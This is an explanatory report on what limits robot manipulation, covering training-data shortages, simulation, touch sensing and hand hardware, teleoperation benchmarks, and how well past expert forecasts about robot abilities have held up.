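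Remote helpers, which robotaxi companies also use, let one person serve more robots by shortening each stop. If someone watching through the robot's cameras could sort out a failure in 30 seconds instead of two minutes, one person could serve eight robots at 95% reliability instead of two, and 40 at 99% instead of ten. The helper could also cover robots in many buildings, which evens out the busy moments. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, told Epoch AI that many unusual cases needed a person to steer. But a remote helper can't pick up a plate that has rolled out of the arm's reach, and depends on the robot to recognise that it needs help. Remote help also saves much labour only if the robot does most of the work itself. Neo, the humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000, has done chores while a person in a virtual-reality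 headset steered it, as DeGeurin notes. When one person steers one robot, that person spends at least as much time as the owner saves.

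## Is a shortage of data what holds robots back?

More training data clearly makes robots better. Figure tested its humanoid on three chores in 30 homes it had never entered. The robot succeeded 56% of the time when Figure had first trained the model on recordings of people at work, and 9% of the time when it hadn't. It is much less clear how much data a robot needs to be reliable, or whether collecting more is the quickest way to get there. Estimates of how long it will take to collect as much robot data as language models had text range from a few months to 100,000 years, depending on the assumptions.

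### The 100,000-year gap

Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes and put on the internet. Nobody has kept a comparable record of physical action. An omelette recipe lists the steps but doesn't explain how hard to grip the egg, because every reader knows. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that manipulation, unlike language or image recognition, has no internet-scale body of examples. This could explain much of the slow progress in manipulation. Computers learned to translate and to label photographs once researchers had millions of examples from the web, while robots still failed when a rubber duck came in a plastic bag.

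Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and cofounder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, put a number on the difference. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an essay for the journal Science Robotics, starts with the text and images that developers use to train a large model and converts them into the time a person would need to read and view them. The answer is about 100,000 years. Text alone gives a figure of that size. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each worth three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever sleeping:

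15 trillion × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years

Robots need video paired with the matching motion commands. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. If robots gain one year of data per year, they will catch up in 100,000 years.

The small number looks right for 2025. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team combined data from nine open robot datasets, for a total of just over 11,000 hours. More than 3,600 of those hours are simulated. The remaining 7,800 or so are from real robots, which is less than eleven months of continuous recording.

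The large number is shakier, because reading time is an odd unit for camera images. Suppose a policy splits each image into 256 tokens and receives ten images a second from each of three cameras. Half a million hours of recording would contain about 14 trillion tokens, almost as many as the text in the example. Most would be nearly worthless, since one frame of a kitchen looks much like the next. Still, the same recordings fill almost the whole gap if it is measured in tokens, but less than a thousandth of it if it is measured in hours.

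Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robots must learn everything from robot data, and need as much of it as language models need text. Many policies start from a model that already handles images and text, so they don't need robot data to learn what a cup is. In the LEAF tests, language models steered a simulated arm with some success. A robot that does laundry may also not need as much data as a language model does. Goldberg uses the 100,000-year figure to argue that engineers need a faster way to collect data, not to predict a wait that long.

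### Five sources of robot data

| Source | Cost of one more hour | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator's time and a robot's | Most real homes and workplaces; usually, what a hand would feel |
| Handheld or worn devices | A person's time and a cheap device | The robot's own arm, with its limits of reach and strength |
| Video of people working | Very little, if people film what they do anyway | Forces, exact finger positions, any robot |
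| Simulation | Computing | Accurate friction and deformation |
| Robots already at work | Little more than storage | Jobs that robots don't yet do |

Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because it records the commands the robot has to reproduce. It is also slow. Goldberg compares it to puppeteering, and Generalist says operators move less fluidly because they get no force feedback, see the scene poorly and work with a delay. The Qwen team had to slow its videos of human hands by a factor of 1.7 to 4 to match its robot recordings. An hour of ordinary human work may therefore contain two or more times as much manipulation as an hour of teleoperation.

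Collecting 100,000 years of teleoperation, or 876 million hours, would cost about $44 billion if an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, an invented round figure. It would take 438,000 people, each with a robot, a full working year. Several technology companies spend more than that amount of money on data centres each year.

Recording without a robot is cheaper. *RDT2* collected more than 10,000 hours of recordings in many places with a portable handheld device. Devices of this kind are usually a gripper with a camera attached, so the gripper in the recording resembles the robot's and the model can copy its path. Generalist collected its data with low-cost devices that people wore during millions of activities. With either kind of device, a person can reach into places where the robot's arm won't fit, and the recording doesn't show which movements the robot could follow.

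Video of bare hands costs even less to collect. Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled a million hours of people handling things, or about 114 years, in *HumanNet*, and Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video in total. But video contains no robot commands. Software has to work out from a flat picture how each finger moved in three dimensions, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to do this precisely enough in the foreseeable future. Hoque and colleagues avoided the problem by recording with Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose cameras track every finger joint. They recorded 829 hours, all of tabletop tasks.

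The Qwen team turned video of people into robot data by replacing each person's arm with a robot's. Its software tracks the hand and treats the gap between the thumb and the first two fingers as the opening of a gripper. It then erases the person's arm, fills in the background and draws a robot arm that follows the same path. Repeating this for 15 robot arm models turned 1,933 hours of video into 24,808. Those hours make up 65% of the team's 38,100-hour collection, but all the human movement in them comes from the original 1,933. Two companies that report the same number of hours may therefore have recorded very different amounts of movement.

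### Why simulation taught robots to walk but not to grasp

Simulators produce experience faster than any other source. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube on 13,000 simulated years of experience, about an eighth of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap, and the hand still usually failed at the hardest scrambles.

Walking has gone much better. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for walking and balance that the company trained entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 simultaneous environments with varied physical properties. The controller then worked directly on real robots.

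Most of the difference comes from what the robot touches. A walking robot depends mainly on its own body, which its maker can weigh and measure, and on a floor that stays still. Its feet meet the floor in a few places, and if one step lands slightly wrong, the next can make up for it. A robot that grasps depends on objects its maker never measured. To lift a glass between two fingers, it needs

2μN ≥ mg

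where *N* is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction and *mg* is the weight of the glass. For a 300-gram glass with μ at 0.4, each finger has to press with about 3.7 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, that rises to 7.4 newtons, and a policy that learned the lighter grip drops the glass. It could learn to press hard every time, but then it would crush a paper cup.

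No programmer can look up the right friction coefficient μ for every surface, because friction depends on microscopic features and changes as the object slides. Grippers and objects also deform slightly where they meet. According to Goldberg, an error smaller than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a simulation can look perfect and still teach the wrong movement. OpenAI's remedy was to vary the friction at random, which prepares a robot only for the kinds of variation someone thought to include.

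### What more data has achieved

Generalist has some of the highest reported success rates. It trained its GEN-0 (November 2025) and GEN-1 (April 2026) models on recordings of people, with no robot data, and then trained GEN-1 further on about one hour of robot data per task.

| Task | GEN-0's design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
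| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The effect of pretraining on GEN-0 is fairly clear, because the comparison is between versions of one model and the average success rate more than tripled. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more than 500,000 hours of data, compared with about 270,000 for GEN-0, but Generalist also used more computing, let the newer model learn from its own attempts and changed how the model runs on the robot. Its announcement doesn't separate these effects. Generalist also says that not every task reached 99%, so the three in the table are probably among its best.

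*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of data volume by training separate versions of one model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people at work. Each version then received the same robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task. The tasks, for a robot with two many-jointed hands, included sliding a single card off a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, with credit for partly finished work, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

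They also measured how well each version predicted human hand movements in videos it had not seen. The error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

Here *L* is the average squared error and *D* is the amount of data, so each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. A regular relation like this is called a scaling law, and developers of language models have used such laws to predict what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

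Zheng and colleagues define *D* as hours, but the formula works only if *D* is in thousands of hours. Otherwise the predicted error would reach zero at about 3,000 hours, and the measured error was still falling at 20,000 hours. Even with *D* in thousands, the formula predicts zero error at about 3 million hours, or 340 years, so the line has to flatten before then. At its average rate of increase, the score would reach its maximum of 1 at around 170,000 hours, or 19 years. The law is a reasonable guide to the next doubling or two of data, but not to the effect of 100,000 years of data.

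In both projects the robots were trained on demonstrations of each task, and the main results don't show how they would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence considers that the harder problem, and notes that companies often film impressive robot videos in the place where they collected the training data, or somewhere very similar. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. That data included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, recorded in roughly 100 homes. Most of the rest came from other robots and from the web.

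In September 2026, Figure measured how well its Helix 2.5 model performed in unfamiliar homes. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the objects had not appeared in the training data for those chores. The robot got no credit for partly completing a chore, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in even once for safety.

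The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 52% to 61%, and wider if attempts in the same home tend to succeed or fail together.

The 9% came from a model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people. This is a fair test of whether Index helps, but it probably exaggerates Figure's lead over other methods, because the weaker model started from random weights, without the training on images and text that Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started with. Helix 02 is a better comparison. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much data on the chores, and Helix 02 had achieved that rate at a single site where Figure had already collected data.

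极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's peers say its model can't generalise at all. Whether they are right depends on the kind of generalisation they mean. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) points out that the homes and objects in the test were new to the robot but the chores weren't. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can work in new places, but it doesn't show whether the model can do new chores.

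A 56% success rate is far from what a household needs. If the robot cleared all 14 toys at its average success rate, it put away each toy about 96% of the time. To clear them all on 99 evenings out of 100, it would need to put away each toy about 99.93% of the time. It was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

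### When would the gap close?

Generalist's 500,000 hours are about 57 years of continuous recording, far more than the single year in Goldberg's calculation but only about 1/1,750 of the 100,000 years. Its data grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. If that growth is exponential, the data doubles every 5.6 months and would reach 100,000 years after almost eleven more doublings, which would take about five years and end in 2031.

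But if Generalist adds a constant 46,000 hours each month, the gap closes in about 1,600 years. A straight line and an exponential curve both fit two points exactly, so two points can't show which is right. There is some reason to favour the line, because Generalist said in November that it was adding about 10,000 hours a week, and that pace alone would have brought it to around 480,000 hours by April.

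Two data points also can't show how noisy the growth is. If "more than half a million" meant 550,000 hours, the exponential estimate would drop from five years to a little over four. For the estimate to hold, exponential growth would have to continue far beyond anything yet seen, and someone would have to pay for the data. Near the end, Generalist would be collecting hundreds of millions of hours within a few months.

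The answer is very different for Figure's own data collection. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning or stocking shelves. The app had received over 16 million videos and paid out $15 million, or a little under a dollar a video. Uploads ran at 30 minutes of video per second, which is 4.9 years of video a day. At that rate, Index would collect 100,000 years of video in about 56 years, and at the hundredfold increase that Figure plans, in under seven months. By the time of the Helix 2.5 test, the rate was about 35 minutes per second, so nearly all of the planned increase was still to come.

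These are uploads, though, and Figure discards clips that are fraudulent, of poor quality or too similar to ones it has. Figure did not disclose in its announcement how much it keeps. Goldberg's strict definition requires robot commands, so neither Index nor Generalist's recordings would count. The results suggest that this definition is too strict, since human recordings clearly help. If human video counts, YouTube already holds a third of the missing data, but researchers lack a good way to extract movements from it.

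### Better data, or better engineering

Goldberg agrees that general learning methods will eventually win, as they did in language, and disagrees with the data enthusiasts mainly about how to get there. He recommends what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which uses separate modules for tasks such as planning a path or rejecting bad sensor readings. Engineers can test and repair each module on its own, and many come with mathematical guarantees. Combined with learned parts, these modules can make a robot reliable enough to sell now, and the robot then records data while it earns money. Ambi's parcel sorters had collected 22 years of data in four years this way.

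At that rate Ambi would need about 18,000 years to close the gap, so Goldberg's route also depends on rapid growth. Ambi's data also cover only parcels, and Goldberg admits that robots would have to spread step by step into neighbouring skills. As a founder of Ambi, Goldberg has a stake in this argument, just as Figure and Generalist have a stake in the value of large datasets. Other specialists are divided too. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarised a heated debate on the question.

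Another objection is that data matters but volume is the wrong way to measure it. The Qwen team argues that data from different robots can interfere with each other in training. One robot may record "forward" relative to its base and another relative to its camera, so the same numbers stand for different movements. The team expressed every movement relative to the camera, so that movements that look alike have similar numbers. The resulting model beat π0.5 in tests designed to differ from the training data, although its own 38,100 hours of training data came entirely from public sources and consisted mostly of the redrawn videos.

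Variety in training data seems to matter more than repetition. Zheng and colleagues cite research by Hu and others, who found that a policy performs better in new situations as it trains in more places and with more objects, while extra demonstrations of the same thing soon stop helping. The hundred or so homes in π0.5's training data fit this finding. A single narrow job can require little data if the data is chosen carefully. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough to train a dexterous parcel-handling policy.

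A small amount of matched data can also make a large amount of loosely related data more useful. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues supplemented a large video collection with recordings of people (about 50 hours) and robots (four hours) doing similar tabletop tasks in front of the same cameras. Their model then learned to fold a shirt from 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration, with an average score of 0.88. Versions that lacked either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed.

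Physical Intelligence found something similar by varying the robot training data. A model trained on little robot data represented human and robot recordings as unrelated, but one trained on a large and varied set of robot tasks represented them similarly and could learn from the human examples. If this holds generally, cheap human video can replace much of the robot data, but engineers would still need varied robot recordings to make full use of it.

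Figure's plans would test the volume theory fairly directly. If Index grows a hundredfold and success in unfamiliar homes climbs well past 56%, a shortage of data was a large part of the problem. If the success rate barely moves, the obstacle is probably something that video doesn't record, and touch would be an obvious candidate.

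## Are hands and the sense of touch what hold robots back?

Touch is the most obvious thing missing from video of people at work, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots will not become dexterous without it. But for the tasks researchers now test, control seems to be the first obstacle. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people steering two-armed robots completed all 18 real-world tasks, while the best policy on the same robots succeeded 12.8% of the time. Fingers and touch probably matter more for jobs that nobody has managed to do by steering a robot, and tests rarely include those jobs.

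### Brooks's argument

In 2025, humanoid makers such as Figure and Tesla said they would teach robots manual skills from video of people. Brooks replied with an argument that has four steps:

1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. End-to-end learning, in which a network learns to go from input to finished output without hand-written steps in between, has succeeded with speech, images and text. Each success relied on an engineered way of capturing the signal.
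3. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, meaning a way to record it, store it and play it back.
4. Video of hands will therefore not teach robots dexterity, however much of it companies collect.

Software for speech, images and text built on existing ways of representing each. Speech software typically samples the sound about 16,000 times a second, cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond slices and separates each slice into frequency bands. Much of this method comes from telephone engineers, who had to fit many calls onto one wire while keeping them understandable. Image networks copied a structure that neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For text, writing had already turned language into symbols. In all three cases, people could check that a recording kept what mattered by listening, looking or reading. They can't check a recording of touch this way, because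 nobody can play back a sensation such as the feel of a wet cup.

Less of the engineering was essential than Brooks suggests, since many image networks now do without the layers inspired by the visual cortex, and some speech systems learn from the raw sound wave. But a person can understand a conversation from a recording alone, which shows that the microphone captured enough information. Similarly, if a person could do a job by controlling a robot that has no sense of touch, the fourth step would look much weaker, at least for that job.

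Brooks also doubts that today's policies learn the right kind of thing. Policies react to each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If he is right, the problem is in how robots are controlled, and better fingers would not fix it. Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a stake in the question, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

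### What fingertips contribute

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes her about four times as long. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. Finally she straightens the matches in the box, gets hold of one, fumbles it into position and lights it.

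The videos show one woman doing one task, and she succeeded. Epoch AI finds that robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people and does not consider speed the main obstacle to using them. By that standard, a robot no clumsier than the woman with numbed fingers would be fairly good. But unlike a robot trained on video, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and she had learned to handle small objects with full feeling in her fingers.

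The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes. Coiled nerve endings called Meissner corpuscles pick up the tiny vibrations of an object that has started to slip. Johansson's experiments in the 1980s showed how people use this signal. They squeeze an object only slightly harder than they need to, and when it begins to slip, they tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second, often without noticing.

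Touch gets around the problem of unknown friction. A person can pick up a glass with the light grip that suits a dry surface and tighten it if the glass turns out to be wet. A robot without touch has to judge friction from the look of the glass, squeeze hard every time, or watch for slipping through a camera, though its fingers may block the view of where the slip begins.

### Why most robots still have two fingers

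Laboratories have built many copies of the human hand, but Brooks says that none has led to a design in real use, and two parallel fingers remain the standard. The mechanics explain much of this. A finger is a lever, so to press with force *F* at a distance *L* from the knuckle, the joint needs a torque of

τ = F × L

Pressing with 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water, at the end of an 8 cm finger takes 2.4 newton-metres of torque. Suppose a motor slim enough to fit inside the finger supplies 0.01 newton-metres. It then needs a 240:1 gear reduction, which multiplies the motor's inertia at the fingertip by the square of that ratio, or nearly 60,000. If the finger bumps into a shelf, the motor cannot stop in time and the gear teeth absorb the impact. Friction in the gears also makes light contact undetectable at the motor, so the hand needs separate touch sensors at the fingertips,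 where they wear out fastest.

Designers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as in the Shadow hand that OpenAI used in its Rubik's Cube work. But the cables stretch and fray, and the motors make the forearm bulky. A two-finger gripper needs only one motor, which fits in the palm.

Hands with more joints also break down more often. If each joint had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a hand with 20 joints would fail in about 18% of months. A warehouse gripper that makes 300 picks an hour, 20 hours a day, closes about 2 million times a year. *What Humanoid Robots Can't Grasp*, a newsletter essay by a former Tesla employee, argues that advocates of humanoids underestimate this strain, and that repairs cost more as the body gets more complex. The purchase price may be an easier problem than breakdowns. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University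 published a design for a four-fingered hand with about $2,000 of parts, but a hand that is cheap to build still costs a lot if its failures stop a production line.

### A person steers the same robot

Having a person control a robot shows what its hardware can do, as with Stanford's PR1. If a person can complete a task by controlling the robot but a policy fails at the same task on the same robot, the arms and grippers were good enough.

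Chen and colleagues ran this test on three models of two-armed robot, with six tasks each, including stacking bowls, hanging mugs, capping a pen and plugging in a charger. The robots had one camera above the work and one on each wrist, but no touch sensors. For every task, operators recorded 100 demonstrations by moving a second arm of the same model while the robot copied its movements. Each policy trained on these recordings and had ten attempts per task. Staff put the objects back in recorded positions before each attempt, and three judges scored the attempts without knowing which policy had made them.

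The best of ten policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts. It stacked the bowls six times out of ten but never hung the mugs, capped the pen or plugged in the charger. Expert operators succeeded every time. If they also made 180 attempts, their true failure rate was probably below 2%.

The policies have improved since then without touch. On 4 August 2026 the top success rate was still 12.8%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). By November, *SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) had reached 33.9%, nearly tripling the success rate with the same robot hands. Its policy is π0.5 with further training on robot recordings and an added memory of earlier images. The training also made the policy's internal representation of each image match that of a separate model that perceives scenes in three dimensions. But the new policy still failed nine times out of ten on the robot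 whose six tasks include hanging mugs and capping a pen.

Performance in unfamiliar scenes also suggests that control holds robots back. On the simulated tasks in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the strongest policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those of its training and 34.3% of the time outside them. A lack of dexterity cannot easily explain the drop, because the hands did not change. The drop fits Epoch AI's view that transfer is the main bottleneck.

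### What the steering test cannot settle

The operators' perfect score was close to guaranteed. A task could enter the test only if people could demonstrate it 100 times on these robots to provide training data, and the expert operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, had helped record those demonstrations. This rule would have excluded any task that needed stronger or slimmer fingers than the robots had. Chen and colleagues plan separate tests for touch and for hands with many fingers.

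Operators who use a second arm of this kind commonly stand near the robot and watch it directly. If these operators did, they saw the work in more detail than the robot's three cameras captured, so the result shows that the arms and grippers were sufficient but not that the cameras were.

Brooks could also reply that the operators relied on what they had already learned through touch. Someone who has plugged in thousands of chargers can tell from the look of a plug how it will resist, but could only have learned this by feeling it. Touch might then be necessary for learning a skill even if it isn't necessary for using it. The rise in success rate from 12.8% to 33.9% weakens this reply because it came without any touch data. It doesn't refute the reply, since about two in three attempts still fail and the lack of touch may be part of the reason.

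On RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, however, three experts steering the robots in virtual reality succeeded 76% of the time overall, and 64% on the eight tasks that test precision, such as pushing tubes into narrow holes. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has since done better by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write code that moves the arms. One tool outlines an object in several camera images, from which ordinary geometry gives the object's position, often to within a few millimetres.

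| Controller | All 42 simulated tasks | Eight precision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy, July 2026 | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, RoboDojo team's software | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HexaShell | 69.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HexaShell with task notes | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Expert people | 76.0% | 64.0% |

The same language model went from 4% to 52.5% on precision tasks largely because its new software could measure positions and check movements before making them. The notes, about a page per task, then added facts from earlier runs, including some that only contact reveals, such as how deep a plug has to go. A robot can evidently get some of what a hand would feel from text, if someone has done the task before.

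The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the simulation stops while the model thinks, and Gao and colleagues ran their own evaluation with fewer attempts than the official one. Simulated contact is also simpler than real contact, so these tasks may understate the value of touch. Even so, the results people get when steering a robot are only a lower limit on what its body can do. The experts failed on about a third of precision attempts with a robot that could do most of those tasks.

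These figures may soon be out of date. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) put 44 policies on one scale using four simulated benchmarks and found that the best policy has improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as it did before. Language models that control robots scored about 7 percentage points lower on precision than their overall level predicted, though this result comes from three models that used the RoboDojo team's software.

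### Peanut butter without a sense of touch

Brooks's article cites fifteen household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a humanoid Olympics. Brooks used the list to illustrate how little robot hands can do in general, but Holson had chosen tasks that he expected current methods to fail at. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed force feedback, and that using a key or turning a sock inside out needed a hand with many fingers.

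Within about three months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had done most of these tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how its robots, using simple grippers, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a key, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. Holson told Scientific American that the robots had no force sensing, and admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what such machines could do.

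The average success rate was 52%, which is far too low for a household. Touch might make the difference between 52% and 99%, although Physical Intelligence says it had not used all its methods for raising reliability. The company also trained a version without the pretraining on robot data, which never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the full model. Performance with the same kind of gripper therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned.

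In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, argues that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables years ago if the software had been good enough. He thinks better hardware increases what robots could eventually do, but that software is the present limit. His company sells intelligence for robots, not hands, so one would expect him to say this, but the test results mostly support him.

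### Robots with and without touch

The most direct test of touch would be to give one robot the same job with and without it. In 2017, Roberto Calandra, Sergey Levine and others at Berkeley and MIT came close to this. They fitted a two-finger gripper with GelSight sensors, soft pads with a small camera behind them that photographs how the surface deforms, and recorded more than 9,000 grasps. A network given both touch and vision was more accurate at predicting whether a grasp would hold than one given vision alone. This supports Brooks on a narrow point, that contact provides information cameras miss. The experiment covered only grasping and lifting, and it came before robots could learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of human handling.

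Failures in newer systems suggest that touch would help most in detecting when an object slips. After task notes had fixed many of HexaShell's other mistakes, most of the remaining failures were grasps that slipped. In people, Meissner corpuscles detect this kind of slipping. HexaShell has one crude substitute for touch. If the gripper stops before it has fully closed, the software reports the width of the gap and treats this as a sign that the robot is holding something. On real robots with cameras, the system completed 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks. Amazon's Vulcan already relies on force sensors.

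A touch sensor would be of little use to a policy that doesn't act on its sensor data. In one simulated RoboDojo task, a robot has to pass a key from one gripper to the other and insert it in a lock. Chen and colleagues saw many policies fumble the handover and then go on to the insertion, even though the cameras could have shown that the key was out of place.

Recording touch is also difficult, as Brooks says in his third step, but some researchers have started. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a device that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's hand. The robot's fingers follow the wearer's, and sensors on the robot's fingers record what they touch, while the wearer feels the forces at the joints. This gives a learning system data on both movement and contact. Brooks considers the device a step beyond video but a long way from what a human hand senses.

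### Jobs that steering cannot rescue

Hardware does prevent robots from doing some tasks. Physical Intelligence left out hanging a dress shirt that starts inside out because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve. A narrower gripper might solve this, and the company said it should make that change in its next version. The robot couldn't peel an orange with the bare gripper, which has nothing like a fingernail, and succeeded only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Both problems come mainly from the gripper's shape rather than a lack of touch.

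Other limits come from the link between the person and the robot. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson lists poor control of individual fingers and no sense of touch, along with the missing force feedback. Holson guessed from videos that the usual method is precise to 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel but much too coarse to insert a tight plug. A policy that only copies such demonstrations will tend to have the same limits, however good the robot's hand is.

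Fitting the wiring in a car is a harder case to judge. According to *What Humanoid Robots Can't Grasp*, a worker has to twist, look up and guide the cables through a hole, typically in 20 to 30 seconds, and no humanoid was known to have tried it. If an operator could do the job by remotely controlling an existing robot, that would show that the robot's hand is good enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the gripper, the missing sense of touch, the arm's reach or the operator's delayed and partial view.

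## How accurate have forecasts about robots been?

Enough time has passed to check some forecasts about robots. AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry and build LEGO sets sooner than they have managed to, and expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems much later than it did. Tesla has repeatedly pushed back its target dates for humanoids. Sceptics have been wrong too, as when investors put large sums into humanoid companies that had few customers.

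### What AI researchers expected

The best-documented forecasts come from a survey of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers when each of 32 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

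The exact wording matters when judging the results. The laundry task was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The LEGO task was to "physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with "non-specialized robotics hardware". The 2023 round added an electrician's task, in which the AI was given a one-sentence description and the information a human would get, and had to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans".

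Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within two years, a 50% chance within five and a 90% chance within ten. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to each person's points, which gives the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years, and then averaged the curves of all *N* people:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ F_i(t)

The table compares forecast dates across the three rounds. The forecast date is the point where F(t) reaches 50%. The 2022 dates come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, and the 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

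| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.6 years (early 2022) | 2027 | By 2033 | Close on quality, too slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 years (autumn 2024) | 2027 | By 2033 | Not shown |
| Wire a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 17 years (2040) | Not shown |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Not asked | Not asked | 27 years (2050) | Done |

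The laundry forecast is the hardest to judge. Robots now fold most garments acceptably, but no robot seems to have met the survey's standard. Even Gobano's towel-folding robot is slower than a person, and towels are easier to fold than the mixed clothing in a shop. A generous judge could argue that some laboratory might close the gap within a year if it tried, but outsiders can't check this. The forecast date of early 2022 was too early either way, since a good research robot then folded only 30 to 40 garments an hour.

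The LEGO task is further off. It requires a robot to build any set, which is very demanding, and no laboratory seems to have shown a general-purpose robot that can do it. A robot that places each piece correctly 99.9% of the time, and can't fix its mistakes, would finish a 1,000-piece set only 37% of the time. Furniture assembly, Epoch AI's closest comparison, was still at the earliest research stage in early 2026. The wiring forecast runs until 2040, so it can't be scored yet.

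### Grading the 2016 answers

A 50% date that passes without the event is not much of an error, because about half of such dates should. The fair test is to score many forecasts together. A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities did this in February 2023, using the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here *p* is the probability the panel gave a task, and *o* is 1 if the task had happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. According to Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, the panel scored 0.21. Its forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would have happened by then, and ten had. The score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times further away, or 1.5 times closer. But AI had moved faster than the panel expected in text and code, and slower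 in games and robotics.

The score makes the panel's manipulation forecasts look better than they were. Rethink Priorities used the median answers to one version of the question, which put laundry at 10% within 2 years, 50% within 5.5 and 90% within 10, and LEGO at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 15. For each task, it scored the probability for the latest date that had passed, after allowing laboratories an extra year to show their results. Those probabilities were 50% for laundry and 10% for LEGO. Neither had happened, so the squared errors were 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13.

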